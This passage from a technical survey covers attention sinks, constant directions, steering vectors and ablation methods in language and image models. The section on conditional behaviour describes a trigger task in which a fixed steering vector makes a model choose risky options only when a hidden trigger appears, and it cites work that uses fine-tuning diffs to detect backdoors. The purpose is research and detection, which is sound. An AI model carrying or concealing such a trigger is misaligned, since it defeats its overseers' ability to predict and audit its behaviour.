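Unlike the first token of a text, a sink that forms later can receive information from earlier tokens. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks "catch, tag and release" the tokens that follow them. In their account, a sink catches these tokens' attention, the head adds the sink's value vector to each of them as a tag, and deeper layers use the tag to identify which tokens belong together.

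Zhang and colleagues show how this could work with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the input 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 4. Each number's vector has a second coordinate reserved for the tag. In the first layer, the 2, 4 and 6 attend almost entirely to the separator, whose value vector adds a very large number to their tag coordinate. The 5 and 9 get no tag because they come before the separator and can't attend to it. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tagged tokens, which gives the average.

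The separator's value vector is the same for every list, so it holds no information about the numbers. The tokens that receive it vary, and the second layer depends on which ones do. As in the earlier example, the vector is constant and its weight varies, but here a later layer uses the sink's vector itself, which the model in the earlier example could have done without.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. In another readability test, Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. The head's outputs fell into two groups depending on which sink a token attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17.

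They also tested removal indirectly, by comparing three methods that compress the model by half. OATS preserves a part of the weight matrices that produces the sinks. Wanda and SparseGPT don't preserve it, and the models they compress lose some sinks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the three compressed models did about equally well with no worked examples in the prompt, but the OATS model did increasingly better than the others as the number of examples rose to five. Tags that help the model keep the examples apart would explain this result, but the three methods change many other things about the model, so the gap could have other causes.

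A revised version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, reports that probes can detect from the tags whether a statement is true. Tags that marked only position couldn't contain this information, so either the later sinks' vectors or the weights on them must vary with the meaning of the text. To test whether the model uses that variation, one could give the tokens of a false statement the tags from a true one and check whether the model's answer changes.

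The tagging account is compatible with the idle-head account. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier explanations are probably right about the first token, and offer theirs to explain sinks whose position depends on the text.

Early layers seem to determine where these later sinks form. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) replaced the early activations of tokens that were about to become sinks with the average for ordinary tokens. This often prevented the sink, and later replacements worked better. The paper calls this token swapping, but it is closer to a mean ablation. It tests what creates a later sink, not what information the sink carries.

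### Signals that direct attention to a sink

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the parts of a model that make a head attend to a particular token. A head's score for a pair of tokens is $x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$, where $x_d$ is the vector of the attending token, $x_s$ is that of the token it attends to, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. Splitting $\Omega$ into its singular directions turns the score into a sum of a few large terms. Each term can be traced to the earlier components that wrote into its direction.

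On the Mary-and-John task, Franco and Crovella found signals responsible for attention sinks, which they call control signals. In GPT-2 these signals are in the vector of the token that receives the attention, and in Gemma-2-2B they are in the vector of the attending token. Removing signals their method found affected the models' performance but barely changed the direction of the residual stream.

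This is a removal test, so it doesn't show whether the signals vary. GPT-2's could well be constant, since Ran-Milo and colleagues traced its sink to a query bias and a position signal that are the same for every text. A signal in the attending token, as in Gemma, is more likely to carry information because it could control when each head is idle. Swapping that signal between a token where the head is active and one where it is idle would test this.

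The list of components behind these signals may also be too long. The 2025 method replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the softmax itself and remove signals one at a time until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. For GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, this reduced the average circuit from 205 components to 85. They conclude that many components in the earlier circuits were spurious.

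### Putting content into a sink

Some recent work argues that sinks carry information about the input. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied two models that process sound and video. Zeroing the largest dimensions of the sinks' keys reduced the attention on the sinks and lowered the models' scores on two benchmarks. The paper treats this as evidence that the keys carry information. However, zeroing a key that is the same for every input would have the same effect.

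The same study improved performance by injecting information into the sinks. Because so many heads attend to a sink, anything added to its value reaches most of the text. This shows that a sink can transmit content added to it, but not that an unmodified model stores content there.

*BOS Summary* (2026) lets the beginning-of-text token attend to the whole prompt while the model processes it, and leaves every other token's attention rules unchanged. The first token's vector then depends on the prompt and can pass information about it to later tokens, so an ablation result from the ordinary model wouldn't apply to the modified one.

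### Sinks in image generators

Whether a sink matters can also depend on what the experimenter measures. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) removed sinks from Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer that generates images from text prompts. The sinks in this model move, so Wu and Summa identified the token that received the most attention in each head at each time step. In layer 12, where sinks were strongest, this token got about 9.5% of the attention. They then subtracted 10,000 from the token's scores before the softmax, which reduced its weight to almost nothing.

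For each of 553 prompts, they generated images with and without the intervention from the same random seed. A standard measure of how well the image matches the prompt changed by −0.0005, well within the ±0.002 range they had chosen as negligible. Removing the top five tokens in each head changed it by +0.0011. Scores from a model trained to predict human preferences did not change significantly when they removed one token, and fell by less than 1% when they removed five.

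The images themselves did change. Removing one token per head gave a score of 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where identical images score 0, and removing five gave 0.31. On another measure, which compares whole sets of images, the interventions produced differences of 432 to 996, compared with 115 for a new random seed and 331 for a different sampling method.

In a separate test on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa removed the same token from every head in the layer. Removing the top sink produced a visual difference of 0.347, about 6.5 times the 0.053 from removing a random token. They suggest that sinks carry information about the path from noise to image. The random token is a weak control, though, because the average token among more than 4,200 positions receives only about 0.02% of the attention. Removing a sink that supplied only a constant could also produce this difference.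 Wu and Summa also replaced the sinks' value vectors with their averages, which did not reduce how well the images matched the prompt. Measuring how much that replacement changes the images would be more informative.

A claim that these sinks carry no information therefore has to specify the behavior. They may carry no information about whether the image matches the prompt, but they could easily carry some about how it looks. Removing ten or more of them also lowered predicted human preference more than removing random tokens did. Nearly all of the sinks were text tokens, and Wu and Summa haven't yet determined whether these were padding or meaningful words.

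In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three separate tests on three other image generators. They lowered the sinks' attention scores by 10, set the sinks' value vectors to zero, or deleted the heads with the strongest sinks. Disturbing those heads changed the results more, on average, than disturbing other heads. In the two diffusion models, some of the interventions on the sink positions had little effect. One explanation for the difference is that a head with a strong sink computes something useful at the few positions where it is active, and deleting the head removes that too. All three tests remove something, so they can't distinguish a sink that supplies a constant from one that carries a signal.

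The third model, Infinity-2B, builds an image from coarse to fine. Its main sink is the first token, which represents the whole image at the lowest resolution. Su and colleagues define a sink partly by its low information content, so this token wouldn't qualify if it holds a rough version of the picture. Researchers can't determine whether it does from its share of the attention, but they might be able to by swapping the token between two images.

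## Constant directions in late layers and after fine-tuning

Massive activations and sinks influence a model's predictions indirectly, through the heads and blocks that read them. A constant in the final vector acts directly, because the model only has to multiply that vector by the unembedding matrix $W$ to get its scores. If the final vector is $m + d(x)$, with $m$ its average over the reference distribution, the scores are

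$$W\big(m + d(x)\big) = Wm + W\,d(x).$$

The term $Wm$ adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the text. In GPT-2, part of this amount comes from the last LayerNorm, which adds a learned offset $\beta$ to every vector. This always adds $e_t \cdot \beta$ to the score of a token whose row in $W$ is $e_t$, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out.

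A fixed shift in the scores changes some probabilities more than others. Adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its odds against the other tokens by $e^2$, about 7.4. A token with a probability of 50% rises to 88%, while one with a probability of 0.1% rises only to 0.7%.

### Dimensions that favor frequent words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found that many models have a constant of this kind, and that it favors common words. They ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 100 words each, and looked for last-layer coordinates that were extremely large on at least half of them. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these outlier dimensions, out of several thousand coordinates. (Massive activations are large on only a few tokens, so these are mostly a different phenomenon.)

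They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and had the models predict the next token. Here are six of the eight models:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy after zeroing | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
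| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. Zeroing the outlier dimensions made the first three models predict common words less often and rare words more often. Macocco and colleagues also zeroed everything except the outlier dimensions. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 excerpts and was right 4.7% of the time. Predicting common words this often is a poor strategy, but it gets some answers right because "the" and "a" make up 7.5% of the correct answers.

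A model with such a constant still has to predict other words. Either the outlier dimensions stop favoring "the" where it doesn't fit, or they always favor it and the other dimensions outweigh them. To find out, Macocco and colleagues split each token's score into two sums,

$$\text{score}_t = \sum_{i \in O} h_i\,e_{t,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} h_i\,e_{t,i},$$

where $h$ is the final vector and $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions. In contexts where Pythia-12B predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as they did where the model predicted "the". The other dimensions simply gave "States" an even higher score. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions act like a constant term.

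This analysis used at most ten tokens per model, chosen because the model predicted them about as often when the outlier dimensions were zeroed, so the results may differ in other contexts. Fixing the dimensions at their averages would have been a more direct test. Some of the large values seem to come from fixed parameters. Of the 39 unusually large entries in Pythia-12B's final LayerNorm offset, 20 are in outlier dimensions.

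The pattern also doesn't hold in every case. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel. In StableLM-12B, the outlier dimensions matter but don't favor any particular token. Pythia-12B overpredicted frequent words by training step 500, when it had only one outlier dimension, and it didn't develop many until around step 3,000.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give reason to doubt that the preference for frequent words is fully constant. They looked for a vector $d$ whose scores $Wd$ reproduce how often each token occurs in a large body of text, and found a good approximation in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined. They then wrote the final vector as $\lambda d$ plus a remainder at right angles to $d$. The probability of a token $t$ becomes

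$$p(t) \propto \mathrm{freq}(t)^{\lambda} \times (\text{a factor from the remainder}),$$

so $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model favors frequent tokens. It is high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and falls quickly as the model reads on. It stays high if the passage's tokens are in random order. When Liu and colleagues joined two articles in the middle of a text, $\lambda$ jumped at the join and then fell again.

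The direction is therefore fixed, but the amount along it depends on how much the text so far narrows down the next token. This is compatible with the earlier result because Macocco and colleagues gave every model 100 words of ordinary text, by which point much of the fall may be over, and because the outlier dimensions are only some of the coordinates that contribute to $\lambda$. The preference for frequent words would vary over a reference distribution that included short and scrambled texts, so it would carry information about the context.

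Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 reduced the error rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school math problems from 12.3% to about 10.5%. Equally large changes along a random direction only made the model worse. The best setting helped each of the nine models tested, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two. Rescaling $\lambda$ changes its average and its variation together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

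### Fine-tuning as one added vector

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, can also amount to adding a constant. LoRA, a common method, leaves a weight matrix unchanged and learns a small matrix $\Delta$ to add to it. For an input vector $z$, this adds $\Delta z$ to the output, which generally differs between inputs. In the simplest case $\Delta = b\,a^\top$, and the added vector is $(a \cdot z)\,b$, so the input affects only how much of $b$ is added. If $a \cdot z$ also hardly varies, adding $\Delta$ has nearly the same effect as a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias.

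Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found this in cases where a fine-tuned model generalizes in surprising ways. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, on four tasks:

| Training examples | Test |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the risky option, or always the safe one | Does the model identify itself as risky or safe? |
| Distances and directions from a city known only by a codename | Can it name the city and answer questions about it? |
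| Inputs and outputs of a function with a codename, such as $3x+2$ | Can it describe the function? |
| Choosing the risky option only if the prompt contains a trigger | Does it report having such a trigger? |

To see what an adapter learns, the researchers trained one in a single feed-forward block, at whichever layer worked best. They recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors lay along the same line. They then took the average direction on the training example, scaled it to the adapter's average strength along that direction, and added the result to the original model. They also tried replacing the average direction with the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most.

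On the function $3x+2$, the extracted vectors matched the adapter when added in early layers, but the results varied more and the model generalized less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch did better, equaling or beating the adapter on every task except the trigger task, where both methods scored below the original model.

For the risk tasks, Wang, Engels and colleagues added the trained vectors only at the last token before the answer. For cities and functions, they added them only at the tokens of the codename. The vector for a codename is the same each time, but whether and where it appears depends on the text, and the researchers supplied that information themselves.

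The parallel vectors are also weaker evidence than they look. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the change an adapter makes to each input and the average change. On a set of 17 tasks, the mean similarity was 0.91 for trained adapters and 0.84 for adapters with random weights. Vectors inside a model are already similar to one another, so almost any fixed matrix will map them to similar outputs.

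Gröger and colleagues therefore intervened on the adapters. They split what each adapter adds into its average over inputs and the rest, and ran the model with only one of the two. The first version is a mean ablation of the adapter. The table shows how much of the adapter's benefit remained, averaged over 18 models:

| What the model learned | Only the average | Only the variation |
|---|---|---|
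| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in a given language | 88% | 33% |
| Simple rules, such as repeating the last word of the input | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary mappings: a cipher and a lookup table | 74% | 26% |

The two percentages add up to more than 100 in every row but the last, so the parts can provide some of the same benefit. On the 17 tasks, two other ways of removing the average left 84% and 75% of the benefit. A constant is therefore not strictly necessary for these tasks, though it is largely sufficient. The adapter depends on it much more for traits and mappings.

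They also trained a single vector per layer from scratch and added it at every position. Mean accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original model. Because the added vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two inputs must come from the original weights. An image-generation study, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), reports that fixed vectors raised a preference score by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7.

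Fixed vectors don't suffice when the model lacks the underlying ability. Gröger and colleagues trained an early version of OLMo-2-7B, which had seen only 9 billion tokens of text, to write in 42 scripts. LoRA succeeded with at least 40, and the fixed vectors with 7 or 8. On a later version that had seen 105 billion tokens, the fixed vectors succeeded with at least 38.

### Traces that a comparison of models reveals

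A constant added by fine-tuning is present even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to find out what a model had been trained on. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens.

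To interpret these average differences, they translated the vector into tokens, for example by inserting it into a prompt that gets the model to name what the vector represents. They also added an enlarged copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations and read the text it generated. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its average difference translated to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding the vector while the model answered a request for a joke about a barista produced text about cats.

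They tested 33 models, each trained on a narrow topic or an unusual behavior. An AI agent with access to these readings identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

The constant also affects the models' predictions. Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's component on the same text. In three models trained on false facts, this worsened predictions on the training documents. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of the three, which suggests that the constant is a kind of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a constant lean toward that subject improves the model's predictions during training. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat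 assistant, left little or no trace.

The training method strongly affects how readable the trace is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Readability varied widely even among models with the same quirk that were matched for how often they showed it. A tool that describes activations in words identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases when models were trained directly, but in only 16.3% when the quirk was transferred by training a different model on the first one's outputs.

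They also disagree about a remedy with Minder and colleagues, who found that adding even one unrelated document for every ten about the topic made the traces much less readable. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two kinds of document in equal amounts and used the same tool to compare eight pairs of models. Readability fell substantially in two pairs, rose in two and barely changed in four. They used a different reading method for this comparison, which may explain part of the disagreement.

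Other researchers now use the traces for practical purposes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extends the method to every layer to detect backdoors, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) treats an easily readable trace as a sign that a test model is unrealistic.

### Information about the input and information about the model

It is tempting to say that a constant vector carries no information, but the cat vector clearly says something about the training. The apparent conflict disappears once one specifies what varies. Suppose an experimenter picks the original or the fine-tuned model with equal chance, and separately picks an input at random. Let $V$ be the added vector, which is zero in the original model and always $v$ in the fine-tuned one. Write $I(V;X)$ for mutual information, the amount that knowing $V$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. With $X$ as the input and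 $M$ as the model,

$$I(V;X) = 0, \qquad I(V;M) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Knowing $V$ identifies the model but doesn't help to guess the input. $V$ has the same value $v$ for every input to the fine-tuned model, so swapping it between two of those inputs changes nothing. Swapping $V$ between the two models, however, can turn the trained behavior on or off. Minder and colleagues do this kind of swap in their replacement experiment.

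A constant can hold quite detailed information about training. The fixed vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained on a lookup table performed as well as LoRA, so the vectors must store the table's entries, although the original weights perform the lookup. The outlier dimensions reflect how common each word is in the training text, but they don't indicate which text the model is currently processing.

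A learned vector that the trained behavior depends on is therefore an enabling component across inputs but a carrying component across models. Mixing different kinds of input can also make an enabling component a carrying one. The direction that Tuomi studied in Phi-2 has different averages for prose and code, so in a mixture of the two it could indicate whether the input is prose or code.

### Conditional behavior from an unconditional vector

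Adding the same vector at every position can have different effects at different positions. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained single steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added at the last layer shifted token scores by the same amounts at every position, but it changed probabilities mainly at the first token of the answer, where it favored "To". At most other positions, "To" presumably scored so low that the shift made no difference. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

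Later layers can make an effect depend on the input in more complicated ways. Suppose the unit from the first toy example now computes $h = \max(0,\ t + v - 3)$. The signal $t$ is 2 if the text contains a trigger and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is a constant that fine-tuning may have added.

| | No trigger ($t=0$) | Trigger ($t=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model ($v=0$) | $h=0$ | $h=0$ |
| Fine-tuned model ($v=2$) | $h=0$ | $h=1$ |

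Fine-tuning makes the model respond to a trigger it previously ignored, even though $v$ is the same with and without the trigger. The information about the trigger comes from $t$, which the original model already computed, and $v$ plays the same role as $c$.

Wang, Engels and colleagues found a real example in their trigger task. A steering vector added to the last token of every prompt made the model choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new prompts of the same kind. (What failed was the separate test of whether the model could report having a trigger.)

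They suspect that attention supplies the condition. If the last token's vector is $x$ and $\Omega$ again combines a head's query and key weights, then leaving out normalization, the score for token $j$ becomes

$$(x+v)^\top \Omega\, x_j = x^\top \Omega\, x_j + v^\top \Omega\, x_j.$$

The new term uses the same $v$ every time, but it is large only for tokens with a suitable $x_j$. If the trigger is such a token, the head attends to it whenever it appears and may copy something from it that favors risk.

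To test this, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in every layer of the steered model with those of the original model, and the trigger stopped working. This supports the explanation, though they call the evidence preliminary. Replacing all these queries at once doesn't show which head responds to the trigger.

The condition can also arise outside attention. Sinii and colleagues added a vector just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested which parts of that layer needed to receive it. Letting the vector bypass the attention block kept over half of the gain, and feeding it to the values of a single head recovered the rest. Feeding it to any head's queries or keys made little difference. Since attention weights sum to one, a constant added to every value comes out of the head unchanged, whatever the head attends to. In this case, the feed-forward block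 and the final softmax must produce any dependence on context.

A more precise test would run the model with and without the trigger, and with and without the vector. For each later component with output $y$, one can then compute

$$\big[y(\text{trigger}, v) - y(\text{trigger}, 0)\big] - \big[y(\text{no trigger}, v) - y(\text{no trigger}, 0)\big].$$

This difference is zero where the vector enters the stream, because the vector adds the same amount in both cases. It is 1 at the unit $h$ in the example with $t$ and $v$. The response to the vector begins to depend on the trigger at the first components where the difference is clearly nonzero. An experimenter could then run the model with both the trigger and the vector, replacing the output of one of these components with its output from a run with the vector but no trigger. If the risky choice disappears, and the opposite replacement produces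 it without a trigger, the component carries the condition even though the vector doesn't.

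## Replacing a component's output with a constant

Zeroing the outputs of several components described so far breaks a model, but fixing those outputs at their mean does no harm. The mean is sometimes a poor choice of constant, though. A component is enabling if some constant can replace its output without harming the model, so experimenters have to look for the best constant before concluding that the component carries information.

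### Deleting information and inserting misleading values

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model. The replacement deletes whatever the normal output revealed about the input. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The new value may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with other components' outputs and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

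In one example, a classifier has only two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$. It depends entirely on one component to tell them apart, and is always certain of its answer. If it lost that information and handled the loss sensibly, it would give each answer a probability of 50%. The KL divergence from its normal prediction, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it instead received the component's output for $x'$ while reading $x$, it would be certain of the wrong answer, and the divergence would be infinite. Both replacements remove the same information, so the misleading value accounts for all the divergence above 0.69.

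Zeroing $c$ in the first toy example does damage only by misleading, since $c$ never varies and so has no information to delete.

### The least harmful constant

Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal prediction on input $x$, and $M(x; a)$ its prediction with the component's output set to $a$. The average loss from using the constant $a$ is

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a),\, M(x))\big],$$

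where $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence in most of Li and Janson's experiments. Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ with the smallest $G$, and $G_{\text{opt}} = G(a^*)$. The loss compares the altered model with the original one and ignores the correct answers, so the original model's mistakes count as behavior to preserve.

The replacement could also be random, such as the component's output on another prompt drawn by chance. Li and Janson prove that no replacement does less damage than $a^*$, as long as it doesn't depend on the input. Suppose the experimenter draws $a$ from some distribution without looking at $x$. For each value drawn, the expected loss is $G(a)$, so the overall loss is an average of these:

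$$G_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_a\big[G(a)\big] \;\ge\; \min_a G(a) = G_{\text{opt}}.$$

An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. Zero and the mean are special cases in which the draw always gives the same value.

The proof requires $a$ to be drawn independently of the input $x$. If experimenters picked $a$ to suit $x$, they would use each value only on inputs it suits, where the loss could be lower than $G(a)$. The result therefore doesn't cover replacing the component's output with its output on a prompt chosen to resemble $x$, or adding noise to the component's own output.

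If setting a component to zero or to its mean is harmless, then $G_{\text{opt}}$ must also be near zero, and there is no need to search for a better constant. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B pass the test this way. If using the mean does damage, the result is inconclusive because a better constant may still exist.

The loss from zero ablation splits into two parts:

$$G_{\text{zero}} = G_{\text{opt}} + (G_{\text{zero}} - G_{\text{opt}}).$$

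The term $G_{\text{opt}}$ is the same for every constant the experimenter might use, but a better constant reduces the term in brackets. Li and Janson attribute this reducible part of the loss entirely to misleading values, because $a^*$ gives the model no more information about the input than zero does. For an ideal enabling component, $G_{\text{opt}}$ is zero, so the best constant removes the whole loss.

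The paper acknowledges that the remaining part is not purely the effect of deletion. If a component normally identifies the input exactly, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown", and even the best constant will give them some false information about the input. There is also no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent starting from the mean, which may stop short of the optimum. For both reasons, the measured $G_{\text{opt}}$ can overstate how much the model depends on a component's information.

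### Results on the name-completion task

Li and Janson separately tested each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The table shows the average loss for each kind of replacement and, for the median component, the optimal loss as a share of the loss from that replacement.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share (median) |
|---|---|---|
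| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Output on a random other prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant repairs about 89% of the damage from zeroing and two thirds of the damage from using the mean. When losses are averaged across components before they are compared, these shares rise to 94% and 91%. This suggests that a good constant helps most for the components whose removal does the most damage.

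Mean ablation is therefore weaker evidence that a component carries information than it seems. It preserves the component's average output, but most of the loss it causes here comes from using that particular constant, not from removing information. This doesn't show that most of GPT-2's components are enabling, because many of them hardly affect this task under any replacement. For those components, the total loss is too small for the share due to missing information to mean much.

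The zero-ablation figures also leave out the effect that earlier sections found most destructive, because Li and Janson never replaced outputs at the first position. That position holds the same padding token in every prompt, and they regard it as part of the architecture because it can serve as an attention sink. Zeroing outputs there too could have widened the gap between zero and the best constant further.

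The choice of constant also affects how good a circuit looks, because researchers judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for circuits that kept 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections. The best one they found with optimal constants had 62% lower loss than the best one with means, and 88% lower than the best one with outputs from random prompts. They also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Under the other kinds of ablation, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Much of the hand-built circuit's apparent weakness probably came from the values that replaced everything outside it.

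A good constant can also help locate more precisely where a model retrieves a fact. In a common method, the experimenter hides the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restores the normal output of a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Earlier researchers hid the subject by adding random noise. Li and Janson replaced it with a constant chosen on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

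### A head whose importance depends on the constant

Zero and mean ablation sometimes lead to opposite conclusions. A forum post from May 2026 describes an experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. One of its features responded when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find out which attention head drove the feature, the experimenter ablated the heads in that layer individually:

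| Head | Change in the feature, head set to zero | Change in the feature, head set to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature if we use only zero ablation, but mean-ablating any head does not reduce the feature. These results are from one layer of one model, and the effect sizes are from a single run.

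The post concludes that the apparent circuit disappears under mean ablation. The zero-ablation result isn't enough to establish a circuit, but the mean-ablation result doesn't rule one out. All 2,000 test sequences contained a repeated token, and the experimenter took the mean over those same sequences. If head 3 signals that a token has been repeated, that signal would be nearly constant across them, and replacing the head's output with the mean would preserve it.

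The measurement is also an average over sequences. If the feature responded linearly to the head, fixing the head's output at its mean would leave the feature's average unchanged, however closely the feature tracked the head across sequences. A more informative test would take the mean over sequences with and without repetition, then check whether the feature's average still differs between the two groups.

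Another feature in the same experiment, which responded to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% whether head 6's output was set to zero or to its mean. This is better evidence of a link between the head and the feature, because setting the output to its mean preserves the head's fixed offset, so losing that offset can't explain the drop.

### Cases where zero and the mean agree

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods give much the same result for heads involved in arithmetic. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and then disabled them. The changes are in percentage points:

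| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |

The model normally scores 78.5% on GSM8K and 85.3% on arithmetic. Zeroing five random heads lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points but did not lower its arithmetic score.

Replacing the heads' output with its average instead of zero thus prevents only about a tenth of the loss, so the model seems to need the output to vary. This fits an earlier finding by Nikankin and colleagues that two of these heads attend to the numbers in a sum, one to the first number and the other to the second. Those numbers differ between problems, so no constant could supply them. Still, the loss from using the mean is only an upper limit on the loss from the best constant. Bair and colleagues didn't search for a better constant than the mean, and in GPT-2 the best constant usually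 caused far less loss.

They also found what they call universal heads, mostly in the first two layers. Zeroing one in layer 1 of the same model reduced accuracy to 0% on arithmetic and about 1% on GSM8K, and the model answered every programming problem in one test with the same function for checking prime numbers. Removing a head in layer 0 also damages many tasks, and that head attends overwhelmingly to the first token. These heads seem more likely to be enabling components than the arithmetic heads, but the comparison with mean ablation covers only the arithmetic heads.

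When zero ablation and mean ablation agree, the second result is not always independent confirmation of the first. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they found the 1% of coordinates in the residual stream that best distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, then measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence with those coordinates ablated. In five of the models, the damage from zero ablation correlated with the damage from mean ablation at 0.988 to 0.999 across the 67 points. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2.

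In the five models where zero and mean ablation agreed, the means were around 0.0001 or smaller. The two methods therefore substituted almost the same number, so their results could hardly differ. Mean ablation adds evidence only where the mean is far from zero, as it often is in GPT-2, and the agreement was weakest there.

The control results are more worrying. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the chosen coordinates with zeros, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random coordinates. When they used means instead, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8 points. Mean ablation should be the gentler test, but it more than tripled the damage from random coordinates and removed most of the difference between them and the chosen ones.

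Their procedure may explain this. They describe the replacement as the mean over all units in all layers, at the last word of grammatical sentences. If that was a single number shared by every coordinate, which seems likely because the means are tiny, it would be wrong for most coordinates. Using a separate mean for each coordinate would be a fairer test. Even then, a mean taken at the last word would be a poor replacement for the first token's vector, which massive activations make very different.

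### Splitting the effect of removing a sparse feature

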